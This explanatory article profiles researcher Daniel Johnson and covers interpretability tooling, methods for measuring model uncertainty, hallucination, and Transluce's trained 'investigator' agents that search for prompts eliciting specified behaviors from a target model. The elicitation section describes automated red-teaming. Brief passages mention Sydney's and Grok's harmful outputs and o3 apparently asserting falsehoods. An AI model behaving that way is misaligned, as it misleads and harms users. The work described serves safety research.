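# Daniel D. Johnson's research on model uncertainty, investigator agents and the study of AI behavior

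## Who is Daniel Johnson, and what does he want to understand about AI models?

Daniel D. Johnson is a machine learning researcher at Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems. He studies how language models behave and what inside them causes that behavior. Before he joined Transluce in late 2024, he spent five years at Google, where he worked on getting models to report their own uncertainty and wrote software for looking inside trained neural networks. At Transluce he has worked in teams on automated ways to find prompts that bring out a given behavior.

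He began publishing as an undergraduate at Harvey Mudd College in California, where he earned a joint degree in computer science and mathematics in 2018. Much of that early work was about music, including a neural network that generated jazz melodies over a chord progression. After a year of applied machine learning at Cruise, the self-driving car company, he joined Google Brain in 2019 as an AI Resident. He later became a research scientist and worked at Google until 2024, the last part of that time at Google DeepMind. In the fall of 2021 he started a PhD at the University of Toronto, which he pursued alongside his Google job for about three years.

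In *Research*, the project list on his website, Johnson describes varied projects from his years at Google, including a layer that learns to add edges to the graph of a computer program, a family of diffusion models for text (they generate data by learning to reverse its gradual corruption), and contributions to Dex, an experimental programming language. From 2023 on, uncertainty was a main theme of his work, which led to "Experts Don't Cheat" (2024), a method for measuring what a model does not know.

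On December 2, 2024, Johnson announced on X that he had left Google DeepMind for Transluce, to build open technology for "understanding and anticipating new AI behaviors". He still appears to work there. His homepage listed Transluce as his employer in June 2026, and *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw et al., 2026), a catalog of odd model behaviors that Transluce published that July, lists him as the fourth of six authors.

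### Prompts, responses and training

A language model turns text into probabilities. The text that goes in is the prompt. For each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, the model computes a probability; a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The tokens that accumulate this way are the response. So the probability of a whole response *y*, made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, to a prompt *x* is a product:

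p(*y* | *x*) = p(*y*₁ | *x*) × p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

A model therefore has a spread of possible answers to a prompt, and the same question asked twice can get two different ones.

Developers first fit these probabilities to a very large body of text, then adjust them. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which makes similar responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, some procedure scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring responses more probable and the others less probable. The scores often come from people who compared pairs of responses and picked the one they preferred. This training can also change behaviors that nobody intended to change. *Predictive Data Debugging*, from Goodfire, a company that works on interpreting models, describes a method for predicting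 from a set of such preferences, before any training, which behaviors reinforcement learning will amplify or suppress.

Johnson was the second of five authors on a 2023 paper about the same kind of training, *A Density Estimation Perspective on Learning From Pairwise Human Preferences*. It argues that people's choices between responses reveal an implicit probability distribution, and that training on those choices amounts to estimating that distribution. If the developers are wrong about how the annotators choose, the model will be badly adapted, however well the training itself goes.

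Nobody can check the outcome by trying every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible twenty-token prompts, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try. The founders of Transluce wrote in their opening letter of October 2024 that behaviors "grow combinatorially with the space of input prompts". Responses to the same prompt also vary by chance. Some of the behaviors that Chowdhury and colleagues catalogued appear in only 1% of responses to the prompt that triggers them, so a tester who ran that exact prompt ten times would miss such a behavior about nine times in ten.

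The triggers are also hard to guess. In one example from the catalog, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash was asked in English whether to throw a passenger off an overcrowded lifeboat, and it answered in Russian. The researchers say they do not yet have a good explanation.

### Predictability, open tools and personas

On his homepage, Johnson says he is interested in language model behaviors "and the internal representations behind them", and that his goal is technology that makes AI systems act in "predictable, interpretable, and beneficial ways". Being predictable is different from being interpretable. A model could answer the lifeboat question in Russian every time, which would make it predictable on that prompt, without anyone knowing why. A good explanation of one answer may also be no help in predicting the model's answer to the next question. Johnson's research has pursued both goals.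 His work on uncertainty is a kind of fallback, which he describes as a way to know when to trust a powerful model even if people cannot check its reasoning directly.

He also thinks the field lacks tools for understanding and predicting what models do. On his homepage, he writes that he is interested in how researchers can build better ones "as a community". In the December 2024 announcement, he also lists among his aims figuring out which questions to ask to make sure that AI systems are safe to deploy. If researchers don't yet know which questions to ask, running more of the existing tests will not settle whether a model is safe.

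His most distinctive stated interest is in what he and others call personas. A language model learns from text by and about a great many characters, real and invented, and in conversation it tends to produce text as one recognizable sort of character. Johnson wants to know how distinctive personas arise and what connects the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), the narrative structure of its input and output text, and the "character archetypes" that appear when it runs.

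The idea is attractive because, if a model's responses to a million different prompts mostly depend on which persona it has taken on, a researcher could study a modest number of personas and skip most of the prompts. Some notorious failures at least seem to fit this pattern. Chowdhury and colleagues mention Sydney, the Bing chatbot that told a user to leave his wife, and the episode in which xAI's Grok produced antisemitic content and identified as "MechaHitler". In each case, the bad output came with a whole manner of speaking. But "persona" could turn out to be only a convenient label for habits that training happened to produce together, with no single mechanism behind them. For Johnson, this is so far a research interest and not a result, since his project list had no paper about personas as of August 2025.

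His homepage, his project list and the posts displayed on his X profile contain no forecast of AI risk and no position on AI policy.

### Penzai and Treescope

Johnson had already tried to build better tools while he was at Google. In April 2024 he released Penzai, a library for building, editing and viewing neural networks, together with Treescope, the program that displays them. According to its documentation, Google DeepMind's *Penzai*, the library is meant to make it easy "to do stuff with models after they have been trained".

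Training a large model is so expensive that most researchers work on models that others have trained. They want to read the activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way to its output, or change some of them to see what happens, or replace a component. Johnson (2024) points out in *Penzai + Treescope* that developers mostly write model code for fast training and use, and that such code is awkward to take apart. The usual remedy is the hook, a marked spot in the code where a user can attach a function that reads or overwrites an activation. TransformerLens, a widely used library, offers rewritten versions of common models with hooks throughout. But its users have to keep track of which hooks are active, and at the time of Johnson's paper it could not sample text efficiently or spread a model over several devices. Other libraries use other mechanisms, and each library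 has its own conventions for locating an activation.

Penzai does away with hooks by letting researchers edit the model itself. A Penzai model is a tree of nested objects whose structure matches the computation step for step. Some of the objects do elementary operations, such as multiplying by a matrix of weights. Others, which Johnson calls combinators, only pass data among the objects inside them. Even attention is built this way. Attention lets each position in a text draw on earlier positions in a transformer, the standard design for language models. It compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier one, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to mix the "values" stored at those positions. Penzai's attention object has no arithmetic or parameters of its own. The comparison, the mask that hides later positions and the softmax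 that produces the weights are separate objects inside it, which researchers can see and replace.

Johnson also does not allow configuration switches in the model object. In ordinary code, a stored setting may decide which of several computations runs, so a person inspecting the model cannot be sure what it will do. In Penzai, a user gets different behavior by changing the relevant part of the model. For example, to generate text quickly, the user swaps every attention object for a version that stores earlier keys and values so the model doesn't have to recompute them.

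Researchers edit a model with a search tool called the selector. Suppose a researcher wants to see what each attention head (one of the parallel attention units in a layer) attends to. She uses the selector to find every attention object, then every softmax inside those, and inserts a new layer after each one. This produces a modified copy and leaves the original model unchanged. The new layer might save the numbers that pass through it, or it might set some of them to zero. With a different target, the same few lines of code can add small trainable components to every linear layer, which is an efficient way to fine-tune. The selector also allows edits that would be difficult with hooks, such as replacing part of a network with a linear approximation of itself to separate the linear part of its effect from the rest.

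The researcher sees all this through Treescope, which prints a model in a programming notebook as an outline that folds and unfolds with a click. Inside the outline, it draws arrays of numbers as small colored images. For very large arrays, it shows a slice and a summary of how all the values are distributed. It also shows the name of each dimension, so the researcher doesn't have to remember their order. The query weights in a layer of Google's Gemma 7B, for example, are labeled as 16 heads by 3,072 embedding by 256 projection. A button beside each component copies the code that reaches it. After an edit, the researcher prints the model again to check that the new layer is in the right place. Treescope also works on models from other libraries, including PyTorch, and since August 2024 it can be installed without Penzai.

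The main worked example is a tutorial on induction heads in Gemma 7B. These are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. The user first explores the model's structure and its predictions on simple inputs, then displays the attention patterns throughout the network and picks out heads that seem to be doing this. The patterns alone are only suggestive, so the user finally disables those heads, or patches in activations from a different input, to see whether the copying suffers.

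Johnson hoped the tools would lower the barrier to this kind of research, but the tutorial is thin evidence that they do. The paper is a short one for a workshop, with no user study and no comparison of speed or effort with TransformerLens or its rivals. It does show that the design can handle real models of several architectures (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Pythia) and that the standard experiments can be written as edits to a tree.

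Even with better software, researchers can't edit a model without its weights, and the companies behind the most capable models mostly keep those private. Being able to edit a model also doesn't help researchers decide which of the 10⁹⁴ prompts to try.

### Transluce

Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched Transluce in October 2024, a few weeks before Johnson announced his move. In their letter, they argued that AI companies cannot be the main judges of their own systems' safety because they have a commercial conflict of interest, and that outsiders need tools that are open to inspection and use AI to do most of the labor. The organization now publishes evaluations of models, investigates incidents involving AI agents and trains models to help oversee other models.

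Transluce is funded largely by donations, and a good part of the money comes from employees of the companies whose models it studies. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted gifts. None came from AI developers as organizations. The policy rules out funding that would give a donor editorial control, and it bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluations of that developer's systems. As of November 3, 2026, Transluce had done no paid evaluations. Still, 38% of revenue is a large share for any organization to lose, and the founders' argument about conflicts of interest applies in a milder form. Ten days after that update, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out a six-week pilot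 in which its staff will work on site at OpenAI and review the company's internal alignment evaluations.

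## How can a model show what it does not know?

In March 2023, Johnson wrote *Uncertain Simulators Don't Always Simulate Uncertain Agents*, an essay about hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things with confidence. Training rewards a model for predicting what a writer would put next, and most writers sound confident because they mostly write about things they know. So a model imitates a confident writer even when it lacks a fact. Johnson argues that it divides its probability among the things such a writer might say, when it would be more cautious to express uncertainty.

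Biographers look dates up and hardly ever write that they don't know them. So when a biography reaches the words "was born on", a model whose training data lacked the date will predict best if it spreads its probability over plausible dates and gives almost none to a statement that the date is unknown. Once a program draws one of those dates, the sentence reads exactly like one about a date the model has learned. *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies similar reasoning to legal briefs. A real lawyer doesn't write "I don't know" where a citation belongs, so training on briefs favors inventing a citation over admitting ignorance.

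If this is right, the doubt remains in the model's probabilities and is lost only when the program picks one answer. Johnson had already made use of this uncertainty in R-U-SURE, a system for code suggestions that he published earlier the same month with Daniel Tarlow and Christian Walder. It draws several random completions from a model, which Johnson describes as a proxy for the programmer's unobservable intentions. Then it looks for the suggestion that would be most useful across all of them and highlights the parts that are hard to predict. That makes sense when the doubt is about what the user wants, but one can't tell from the samples how much of their variety comes from the model's own ignorance.

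### Two reasons for a low probability

Kempner Institute's *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* gives two examples of a model writing a word it considered unlikely. Suppose a model writes that Vänern is the largest lake in Finland, having given the word "Finland" a probability of 5%. The low probability is a warning sign, and the claim is false because the lake is in Sweden. If the model instead writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes", having given "lakes" 5%, there may be nothing wrong, since the other 95% could be on "landscapes", "cities" and other words that would also have made the sentence true.

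The variety in the Swedish sentence is aleatoric uncertainty, the spread that would remain even with full knowledge of the process that produces the answers. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and a single probability mixes the two.

Calibration, the usual test of a model's probabilities, doesn't separate randomness from a model's lack of knowledge. A model is calibrated if, for example, the events to which it gives a 50% probability happen about half the time. Suppose one bag holds fair coins, and another holds equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins. A model that can't tell the trick coins apart should give every coin in both bags a 50% chance of landing heads, and it will be perfectly calibrated. For the fair coins, 50% is the true probability. But each trick coin always lands the same way, so the model's forecast for it is off by 50 percentage points.

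One common way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to train several models and measure how much their predictions differ. Another is to start from assumptions about the true pattern and compute how much uncertainty remains given the data. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) shows that both can fail. The researchers created a probability curve that varies quickly in one region and slowly elsewhere, then fitted it with several methods. In the fast region, a group of eight neural networks and a Gaussian process (a standard statistical model that assumes a certain smoothness) both fitted the wrong curve and gave low uncertainty estimates. The eight networks made similar predictions because they all had the same weakness.

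### Letting the model cheat

Their own method uses an exam analogy. A student can improve her guess by peeking at a neighbor's paper only if she doesn't already know the answer. Similarly, if a model's prediction changes after it sees someone else's answer, it must have been missing some information.

To train such a model, the developers collect two independent answers to each question, for example from two randomly chosen experts. They join the question, first answer and second answer in that order, and train the model to predict both answers with the ordinary objective. The model can therefore use the first answer when predicting the second, and it will learn to copy from the first whenever that helps, which the paper calls cheating.

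Nobody has to supply an expert's answer once training is over. The program takes a candidate answer *y* to a question *x* and scores it as a first answer, which gives p(*y* | *x*). Then it puts *y* in the first slot, as if an expert had said it, and scores *y* again as the second answer. Call this p(*y* | *y*, *x*). The estimate of epistemic uncertainty is

V(*y* | *x*) = p(*y* | *x*) × [p(*y* | *y*, *x*) − p(*y* | *x*)]

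For a coin known to be fair, the model gives heads a probability of 0.5. Seeing one head doesn't change that, so V = 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For a coin with either two heads or two tails, heads also starts at 0.5, but one head raises the probability of another to 1, so V = 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. The true probability of heads for that coin is either 1 or 0, so the model's 0.5 is off by 0.5, and V equals the square of that error. If half the coins land heads 70% of the time and the other half 30%, seeing a head raises the probability of another only to 0.58. V is then 0.5 × (0.58 − 0.5) = 0.04, which is again the square of the model's error, 0.2.

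If the model is calibrated, V is the variance of q, the true probability of *y*, across the questions that the model treats alike. In that case, p(*y* | *x*) is the average of q over those questions. Two independent answers to the same question are both *y* with probability q², so the model's probability for that pair, p(*y* | *x*) × p(*y* | *y*, *x*), is the average of q². V is therefore the average of q² minus the square of the average of q, which is the formula for variance.

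Johnson and colleagues call a model second-order calibrated if it correctly estimates this variance as well as the average. With more than two possible answers, it must also estimate how their true probabilities vary together. Their main theorem shows that a model has this property exactly when it is calibrated, in the ordinary sense, at predicting pairs of answers. This is useful because nobody observes q, but a developer can still get calibrated estimates of how it varies by training the model on observed pairs of answers.

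### What the theorem guarantees

If the model is calibrated on pairs, V equals the squared error of its probabilities on average, including on any subset of questions chosen using only the model's outputs. V also gives a confidence interval. With probability at least 1 − β, the true probability lies within √(V/β) of the model's. If V is 0.0005 for a set of coins that the model calls fair, at least 95% of them must have a true chance of heads between 40% and 60%. For the 70/30 coins, the 95% interval is 0.5 plus or minus 0.89, which covers every possible value.

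The two answers must be independent draws from the same process, and new questions must come from the same distribution as the training questions. The assumption that the model is calibrated on pairs of answers is harder to meet, because real models are only roughly calibrated.

For yes-or-no answers, the paper avoids this problem by using a separate set of questions with two answers each, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The method subtracts the model's prediction from each answer and multiplies the two differences. The product for one question is mostly noise, but because the answers are independent, the noise averages out over many questions and leaves the squared error. A developer can use that average to widen a badly calibrated model's intervals until they are valid. The statistician Rina Foygel Barber had proved in 2020 that no method can give tight intervals of this kind from one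 answer per question without further assumptions. That limit does not apply when each question has two answers, although the paper's demonstration used a million pairs.

Even then, the guarantee holds on average and not for each question. Suppose a bag holds 90 fair coins, five coins with two heads and five with two tails, and the model can't distinguish them. It will report a V of 0.025 for every coin, which is the correct average over the bag. The actual squared error is zero for each fair coin and 0.25 for each trick coin.

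### Filtering out false statements

For long answers, V is awkward to use, because any particular sentence has a tiny probability to begin with. The authors use a ratio instead:

C(*y* | *x*) = p(*y* | *x*) / p(*y* | *y*, *x*)

They call this the epistemic confidence. It equals 1 if seeing the answer doesn't change the model's prediction, and it falls toward 0 as the model relies more on the answer it was shown. The fair coin gets 1 and the trick coin gets 0.5. Dividing by the second probability cancels the variation that remains even after the model has seen the answer, such as the choice between "it's" and "it is".

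If the model is calibrated on pairs, the share of answers that the experts would never give is at most 1 minus the average confidence. So a program can draw an answer, compute its confidence C, and decline to reply if 1 − C is above a threshold such as 5%. It can also keep drawing until an answer meets the threshold, or search for the most probable answer that does. All three methods keep the share of answers the experts would never give to at most 5%.

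The filter is meant to remove answers that the experts would never give, which are not the same as false answers. If the experts sometimes repeat a popular myth, the myth passes the filter. A model that has learned the facts but not the experts' usual style will get a low confidence and withhold answers more often than it needs to.

### Three experiments

Johnson and his coauthors first tested the variance estimate on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten categories. More than 50 people had labeled each picture, and they disagreed about the blurry ones. Each model had to predict what fraction of people chose each label and estimate how far off that prediction was. All the models trained first on a larger set with three labels per image, then on half of CIFAR-10H, and were tested on the other half. At each training step, the competing methods received the same two labels per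 image, but as separate examples.

A harder version of the task scrambles the middle of each picture, which makes the task difficult to learn, and splits each category at random into three, which adds variety that no model could predict. The table shows each method's predicted squared error, its actual squared error, and its calibration error, which measures how badly the first two match across the test set (lower is better).

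| Method | Predicted / actual error | Calibration error | Harder task: predicted / actual | Harder task: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, all spread counted as ignorance | 0.142 / 0.065 | 0.076 | 0.682 / 0.161 | 0.521 |
| Eight networks | 0.014 / 0.053 | 0.039 | 0.014 / 0.148 | 0.134 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 / 0.430 | 0.377 | 0.031 / 0.418 | 0.387 |
| SNGP | 0.005 / 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.033 / 0.145 | 0.112 |
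| Epinet | 0.015 / 0.071 | 0.056 | 0.087 / 0.163 | 0.089 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 / 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.134 / 0.154 | 0.022 |
| Pairs, SNGP network | 0.054 / 0.052 | 0.009 | 0.153 / 0.150 | 0.011 |

Evidential deep learning trains a network to output a distribution over possible answer distributions. SNGP gives a network an output layer that approximates a Gaussian process, and Epinet adds a small network whose random input makes the predictions vary. The most informative comparison is with the eight networks, whose reported uncertainty did not change on the harder task even though their actual error nearly tripled. The best pair model tracked the change in error closely, and it matched the most accurate competitors on the original task, with 94.9% accuracy.

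This is strong evidence for the variance estimate on small pictures, but there were two problems. The pair models sometimes overfitted and produced negative variances, which are impossible, so the researchers added a penalty to discourage them. When they only scrambled the pictures, the crude method in the first row did slightly better than the ordinary pair network (0.051 against 0.056, from one training run each). Almost all the uncertainty in that version was ignorance, as the crude method assumes.

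For the second experiment, which used language, the authors wrote a small grammar that produces random true statements about a digit of π, such as that it is six, that it is even, or that its name has three letters. Early digits came up often in training and late ones rarely, so a transformer with 19 million parameters learned the early ones and had to guess the rest. It then produced 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits, and the authors checked them all against a table.

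The model had learned that digit 236 is eight. It gave the sentence "That's eight" a probability of under 6%, because the answer can be phrased in many other ways. After seeing the sentence once, it gave nearly the same probability, so the confidence was about 1. For digit 2506, which the model had not learned, "Sure, that's six" became about four times as probable after the model had seen it once, so the confidence was 0.25. "That's an even number" had a confidence of 0.53, close to the chance of guessing correctly between odd and even.

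The share of false statements was usually at or a little below the theorem's limit. For a given number of answers kept, the filter let through a similar or smaller share of false ones than ranking statements by probability did, or than grouping 10 or 120 samples by meaning and trusting the big groups. The filter needed only one sample, scored twice.

The confidence measure also failed occasionally, when the model sampled an improbable mistake, such as that "eight" has eight letters. The model gave the mistake a far lower probability the second time, which pushed the confidence to about 15,000 when it should never exceed 1. The authors recommend rejecting any answer whose confidence is far from 1 in either direction. This is a sensible fix, but the theory offers no guidance about such cases, because a calibrated model would never produce them.

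In the last experiment, Johnson and his coauthors trained a transformer with 85 million parameters to imitate experts who walk across a grid to a goal. The shortest way crosses a frozen lake of nine squares, one of which is unsafe, and the experts always know which one. The model sees the unsafe square in only half the episodes, so plain imitation would teach it to cross at random in the others. Each training pair held two expert walks with the same unsafe square, so one walk over the ice reveals something about which squares are safe. With the filter set at 5%, the model crossed the lake when it could see the unsafe square and went around when it couldn't. Johnson and his coauthors call this a proof of concept, and they show sample paths but don't count how often the filter fails.

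### Where the second answer comes from

Most text, including web pages, comes with only one answer per question, not a second one written independently. Johnson and his coauthors suggest collecting pairs for fine-tuning, where developers already pay people to write responses. They are optimistic that the method will work on large models, but none of the paper's experiments test that. Being calibrated over pairs of long, free-form answers is also much harder than over pairs of ten labels, and the outliers in the π experiment suggest that problems appear even in the simpler case.

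The choice of experts also matters, because the method treats whatever the two experts have in common as something the model ought to know, and whatever varies independently between them as noise. Johnson and colleagues see this as a strength, because a developer can define the target by example. But since the method measures the distance between the model and the experts, a mistake that all the experts share will look like knowledge. The method also doesn't help when a model has the relevant information but says something false anyway, as OpenAI's o3 seemed to do in a case that Johnson shared in 2025.

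### OpenAI's account of hallucination

Two and a half years after Johnson's essay, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) attributed hallucinations to training and testing that "reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published the research behind it in *Nature* in April 2026, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They agree with Johnson about the early stage of training. They prove that a calibrated model will make errors even if its training text contains none, and even if that text contains plenty of people saying "I don't know". In a simplified setting, the rate of hallucination is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, because the number of facts seen once is a good guide to how many were never seen. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get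 at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also argues that most tests encourage guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or declining to answer, so a model that always guesses will outscore one that sometimes declines. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, although it got about three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors. The paper proposes that each question state its scoring rule. If declining earns 75% of a point, for example, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

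That remedy changes what a model gains by admitting doubt. A developer would also want Johnson's method, which measures the doubt, because a model can't follow the 75% rule without a decent estimate of its own chances of being right. The four models in the *Nature* experiment (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) lacked such an estimate. When the penalty for a wrong answer was three points or more, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

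Johnson's theorem requires calibration, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it on a finished product. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk published in December by the safety research organization FAR.AI, Vempala (2025) argued that later training destroys calibration because it penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as an error. Developers would probably have to train on pairs after that stage, or check the estimates again with fresh pairs.

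Kalai and colleagues also tested a technique that resembles the cheating method. The model answers a question twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. This cut errors in all four models. It also lowered their plain accuracy, but it raised their scores at every penalty once the questions stated the scoring rule. Both answers come from the model, so the technique needs no experts and works on models already in use. Disagreement is a fair sign of ignorance when a question has one right answer, but two good answers to an open question can differ, so the model has to judge whether the difference matters. The cheating method doesn't require that judgment, but somebody has to collect the second answers first.

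## How does an investigator agent find prompts that bring out a behavior?

Johnson's uncertainty method starts from an existing question, but a developer worried about a particular behavior can often describe it without knowing which prompts cause it. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) call the search for such prompts behavior elicitation. They trained one language model, the investigator, to write prompts that should bring out a given behavior in another, the target model.

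Li and colleagues presented the work in July 2025 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Johnson is the third of seven authors, and Li and Chowdhury share lead authorship. Transluce had released a first version on October 23, 2024, about six weeks before Johnson announced his move.

### What makes a good prompt

In string elicitation, the simpler form of the problem, the investigator has to find a prompt *x* that makes the target model produce an exact string *y*. The target's probability of producing *y* after *x* measures how well the prompt works, so no other model has to judge the response. In rubric elicitation, the behavior is described in ordinary language, and a judge model decides whether a response fits the description.

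Earlier search methods often needed a separate long computation for each string, and many of the prompts they found were gibberish. Li and colleagues do the long computation once, when they train the investigator, and then need only a few samples from it for each new behavior.

A prompt can work and still be uninformative. Take the string "over the lazy dog". The prompt "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog" will produce it, and so will "The quick brown fox jumps". The first would work for almost any string, so it reveals little except that the model can copy. The second depends on what the model has learned about a particular sentence. If the only aim were success, the investigator could settle on whichever prompt worked slightly better and never write the other. So the researchers score each prompt on three things:

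log p(*y* | *x*) − β₁ log q(*x* | *y*) + β₂ log p(*x*)

Here p stands for the target's probabilities and q for the investigator's. Training aims to maximize the average score over many strings and the prompts that the investigator writes for them. The first term, the elicitation reward, is zero if the target is certain to produce *y* and becomes more negative as *y* becomes less likely. The second term encourages diversity by favoring prompts that the investigator seldom writes. Without its weight β₁, its average is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, a measure of how varied they are. The third term encourages fluency, because the target gives gibberish a very low probability.

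If both weights equal 1, Bayes' rule shows what the best investigator would do. The rule states that p(*x*) × p(*y* | *x*) equals p(*y*) × p(*x* | *y*), so the score becomes

log p(*y*) − [log q(*x* | *y*) − log p(*x* | *y*)]

The investigator cannot change log p(*y*). The average of the bracket is never negative, and it is zero only when q(*x* | *y*) equals p(*x* | *y*). The best investigator therefore writes each prompt as often as it would come before *y* in text that the target wrote freely. If both "lazy dog" prompts work equally well but the fox prompt is ten times as common in such text, the investigator should write the fox prompt ten times as often.

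In practice, the researchers chose other weights. For their main string experiment they used 0.6 for diversity and 0.1 for fluency, so whether a prompt works matters much more than how ordinary it is.

### Four training steps

Getting a response from a prompt is easy, because it only requires running the target, but finding a prompt that produces a given response is hard. The first two training steps teach the investigator to find such prompts by running the target on many prompts and using the results as training data.

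The researchers first collect pairs of prompts and responses by running the target model on prompts from an existing dataset. They generate each response by always taking the most probable next token. For the main string experiment, they used a million passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and kept the first 64 tokens of each as the prompt.

In the next step, supervised fine-tuning, the researchers swap the two halves of each pair and train the investigator to predict the prompt from the response. Both the investigator and the target start out as Llama-3.1 8B, a model from Meta with eight billion parameters. After this step, the investigator writes prompts on the right subject, such as education for a response about teaching strategies, but many of them don't get the target to produce the response.

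Sethi (2026), in *PTP*, developed this backward step into a separate method by training an inverse model from scratch to predict the previous token rather than the next, using only text that the target had generated. The inverse model needs no access to the target's weights or probabilities, and it can also reconstruct prompts from other models' responses. This method is for recovering the prompt behind a response, but an investigator also has to find prompts for strings that the target may never have produced, and for that it needs feedback on which prompts work.

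The third step provides that feedback through direct preference optimization, or DPO. Its inventors designed it for training on people's choices between two responses. Here the choices are between two prompts, and no person has to make them. For each string, the investigator writes several prompts (five in the main experiment). A program computes how probable each one makes the string, then forms pairs with a winner *x*₁ and a loser *x*₂. The update increases

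log σ( β [log q(*x*₁ | *y*) / q₀(*x*₁ | *y*) − log q(*x*₂ | *y*) / q₀(*x*₂ | *y*)] )

where q₀ is the investigator before the update, each logarithm applies to the whole fraction after it, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The expression rises when the investigator becomes more likely to write the winner, or less likely to write the loser, than it was before. A larger β keeps it closer to where it started. The researchers can then collect new pairs from the updated investigator and repeat the process, though not indefinitely. In one set of tests, performance dropped sharply after too many repetitions, and the investigator began to write gibberish.

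DPO also tends to settle on one strategy. In some runs, the investigator mostly told the target to repeat the string. Adjusting β alone can't fix this, because β controls diversity and fluency together, and a developer may want more of only one.

The fourth step runs DPO again with a penalty for strategies that the investigator has already found. The reward for a prompt becomes

log p(*y* | *x*) − λ log q(*x* | *y*)

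where q is now the average of the investigators from all earlier rounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the repetition prompt produces "over the lazy dog" 82% of the time and the fox prompt 55% of the time. The logarithms are −0.2 and −0.6, so the first round favors repetition. Suppose also that the investigator from that round writes the repetition prompt 37% of the time, a logarithm of −1, and the fox prompt only once in 400 attempts, a logarithm of −6. With λ at 0.5, the second-round rewards are:

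- repetition: −0.2 − 0.5 × (−1) = 0.3
- continuation: −0.6 − 0.5 × (−6) = 2.4

The second round therefore favors continuation, even though continuation is the less reliable prompt. Each round starts again from the supervised investigator, so it doesn't have to unlearn the previous strategy. The final investigator is an average of the investigators from all the rounds. To get a prompt, a program can pick one of them at random and sample from it.

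This procedure is a version of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. The algorithm replaces the hard part of an objective with a straight-line approximation, solves the easier problem and averages the answer into the current solution. Here the hard part is diversity, because it depends on all the investigator's prompts at once. Its straight-line approximation is a separate penalty for each prompt, which DPO can handle. The size of the penalty, λ, is the diversity weight minus the fluency weight. In the main string experiment, λ is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, the same value as in the example.

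### What the extra rounds add

Li and colleagues tested the steps on 4,096 strings that the target had produced from passages of web text, so each had at least one working prompt. The table shows the average elicitation reward, the average reward of the best prompt out of several, and the entropy. Higher is better in every column.

| Investigator | Average reward | Best prompt's reward | Entropy |
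|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

DPO raises the reward but cuts the entropy by more than half. The combined investigator has much more variety and the best top prompts, but its average prompt is worse than DPO's. DPO alone is therefore better for someone who can try only one prompt, and the combination is better for someone who can try several. Some of the added variety may not be useful, since the second round has by far the highest entropy but its prompts work less well than those from supervised training.

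One of the test strings starts in the middle of a sentence, with the word "long", then gives the red panda's weight, home and relatives. The DPO investigator's prompt already stated most of those facts. The second round produced a fact sheet with the animal's common names, size and weight, and the third produced what looks like a news article about genetic research. Both prompts end right after a figure in feet, so "long" is the natural next word. They also contain invented facts, such as a "Congo Red Panda". The fluency term rewards prompts that look like ordinary text, whether or not they are true.

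### From a rubric to a prompt

People are more likely to ask whether a model will endorse a myth, which it could do in many different words, than whether it will produce one exact sentence. For rubric elicitation, the researchers write the behavior as a question about the response, together with the answer they want. The reward is the probability that the judge model gives to that answer after reading the response.

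The team first tried to train an investigator to write a prompt directly from the rubric. On everyday chat prompts, this method and supervised training both had an average judge score of −1.13. The score is the logarithm of a probability, so closer to zero is better. Splitting the problem in two raised the average to −0.70, slightly above the −0.77 of the original prompts that the rubrics came from.

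In the first stage, a model generates a response from the rubric. To get training data, the researchers usually have GPT-4o mini write a question about each of the target's responses and have the judge answer it. The model learns to predict the response from the question and answer. The researchers then train it with the same DPO and Frank-Wolfe steps as before, using the judge's score as the reward. In the second stage, another model generates a prompt to elicit that response, which is string elicitation again. The first stage's response gives the second model a specific response to aim for, but the attempt succeeds if whatever the target writes fits the rubric, even if it doesn't match that response exactly.

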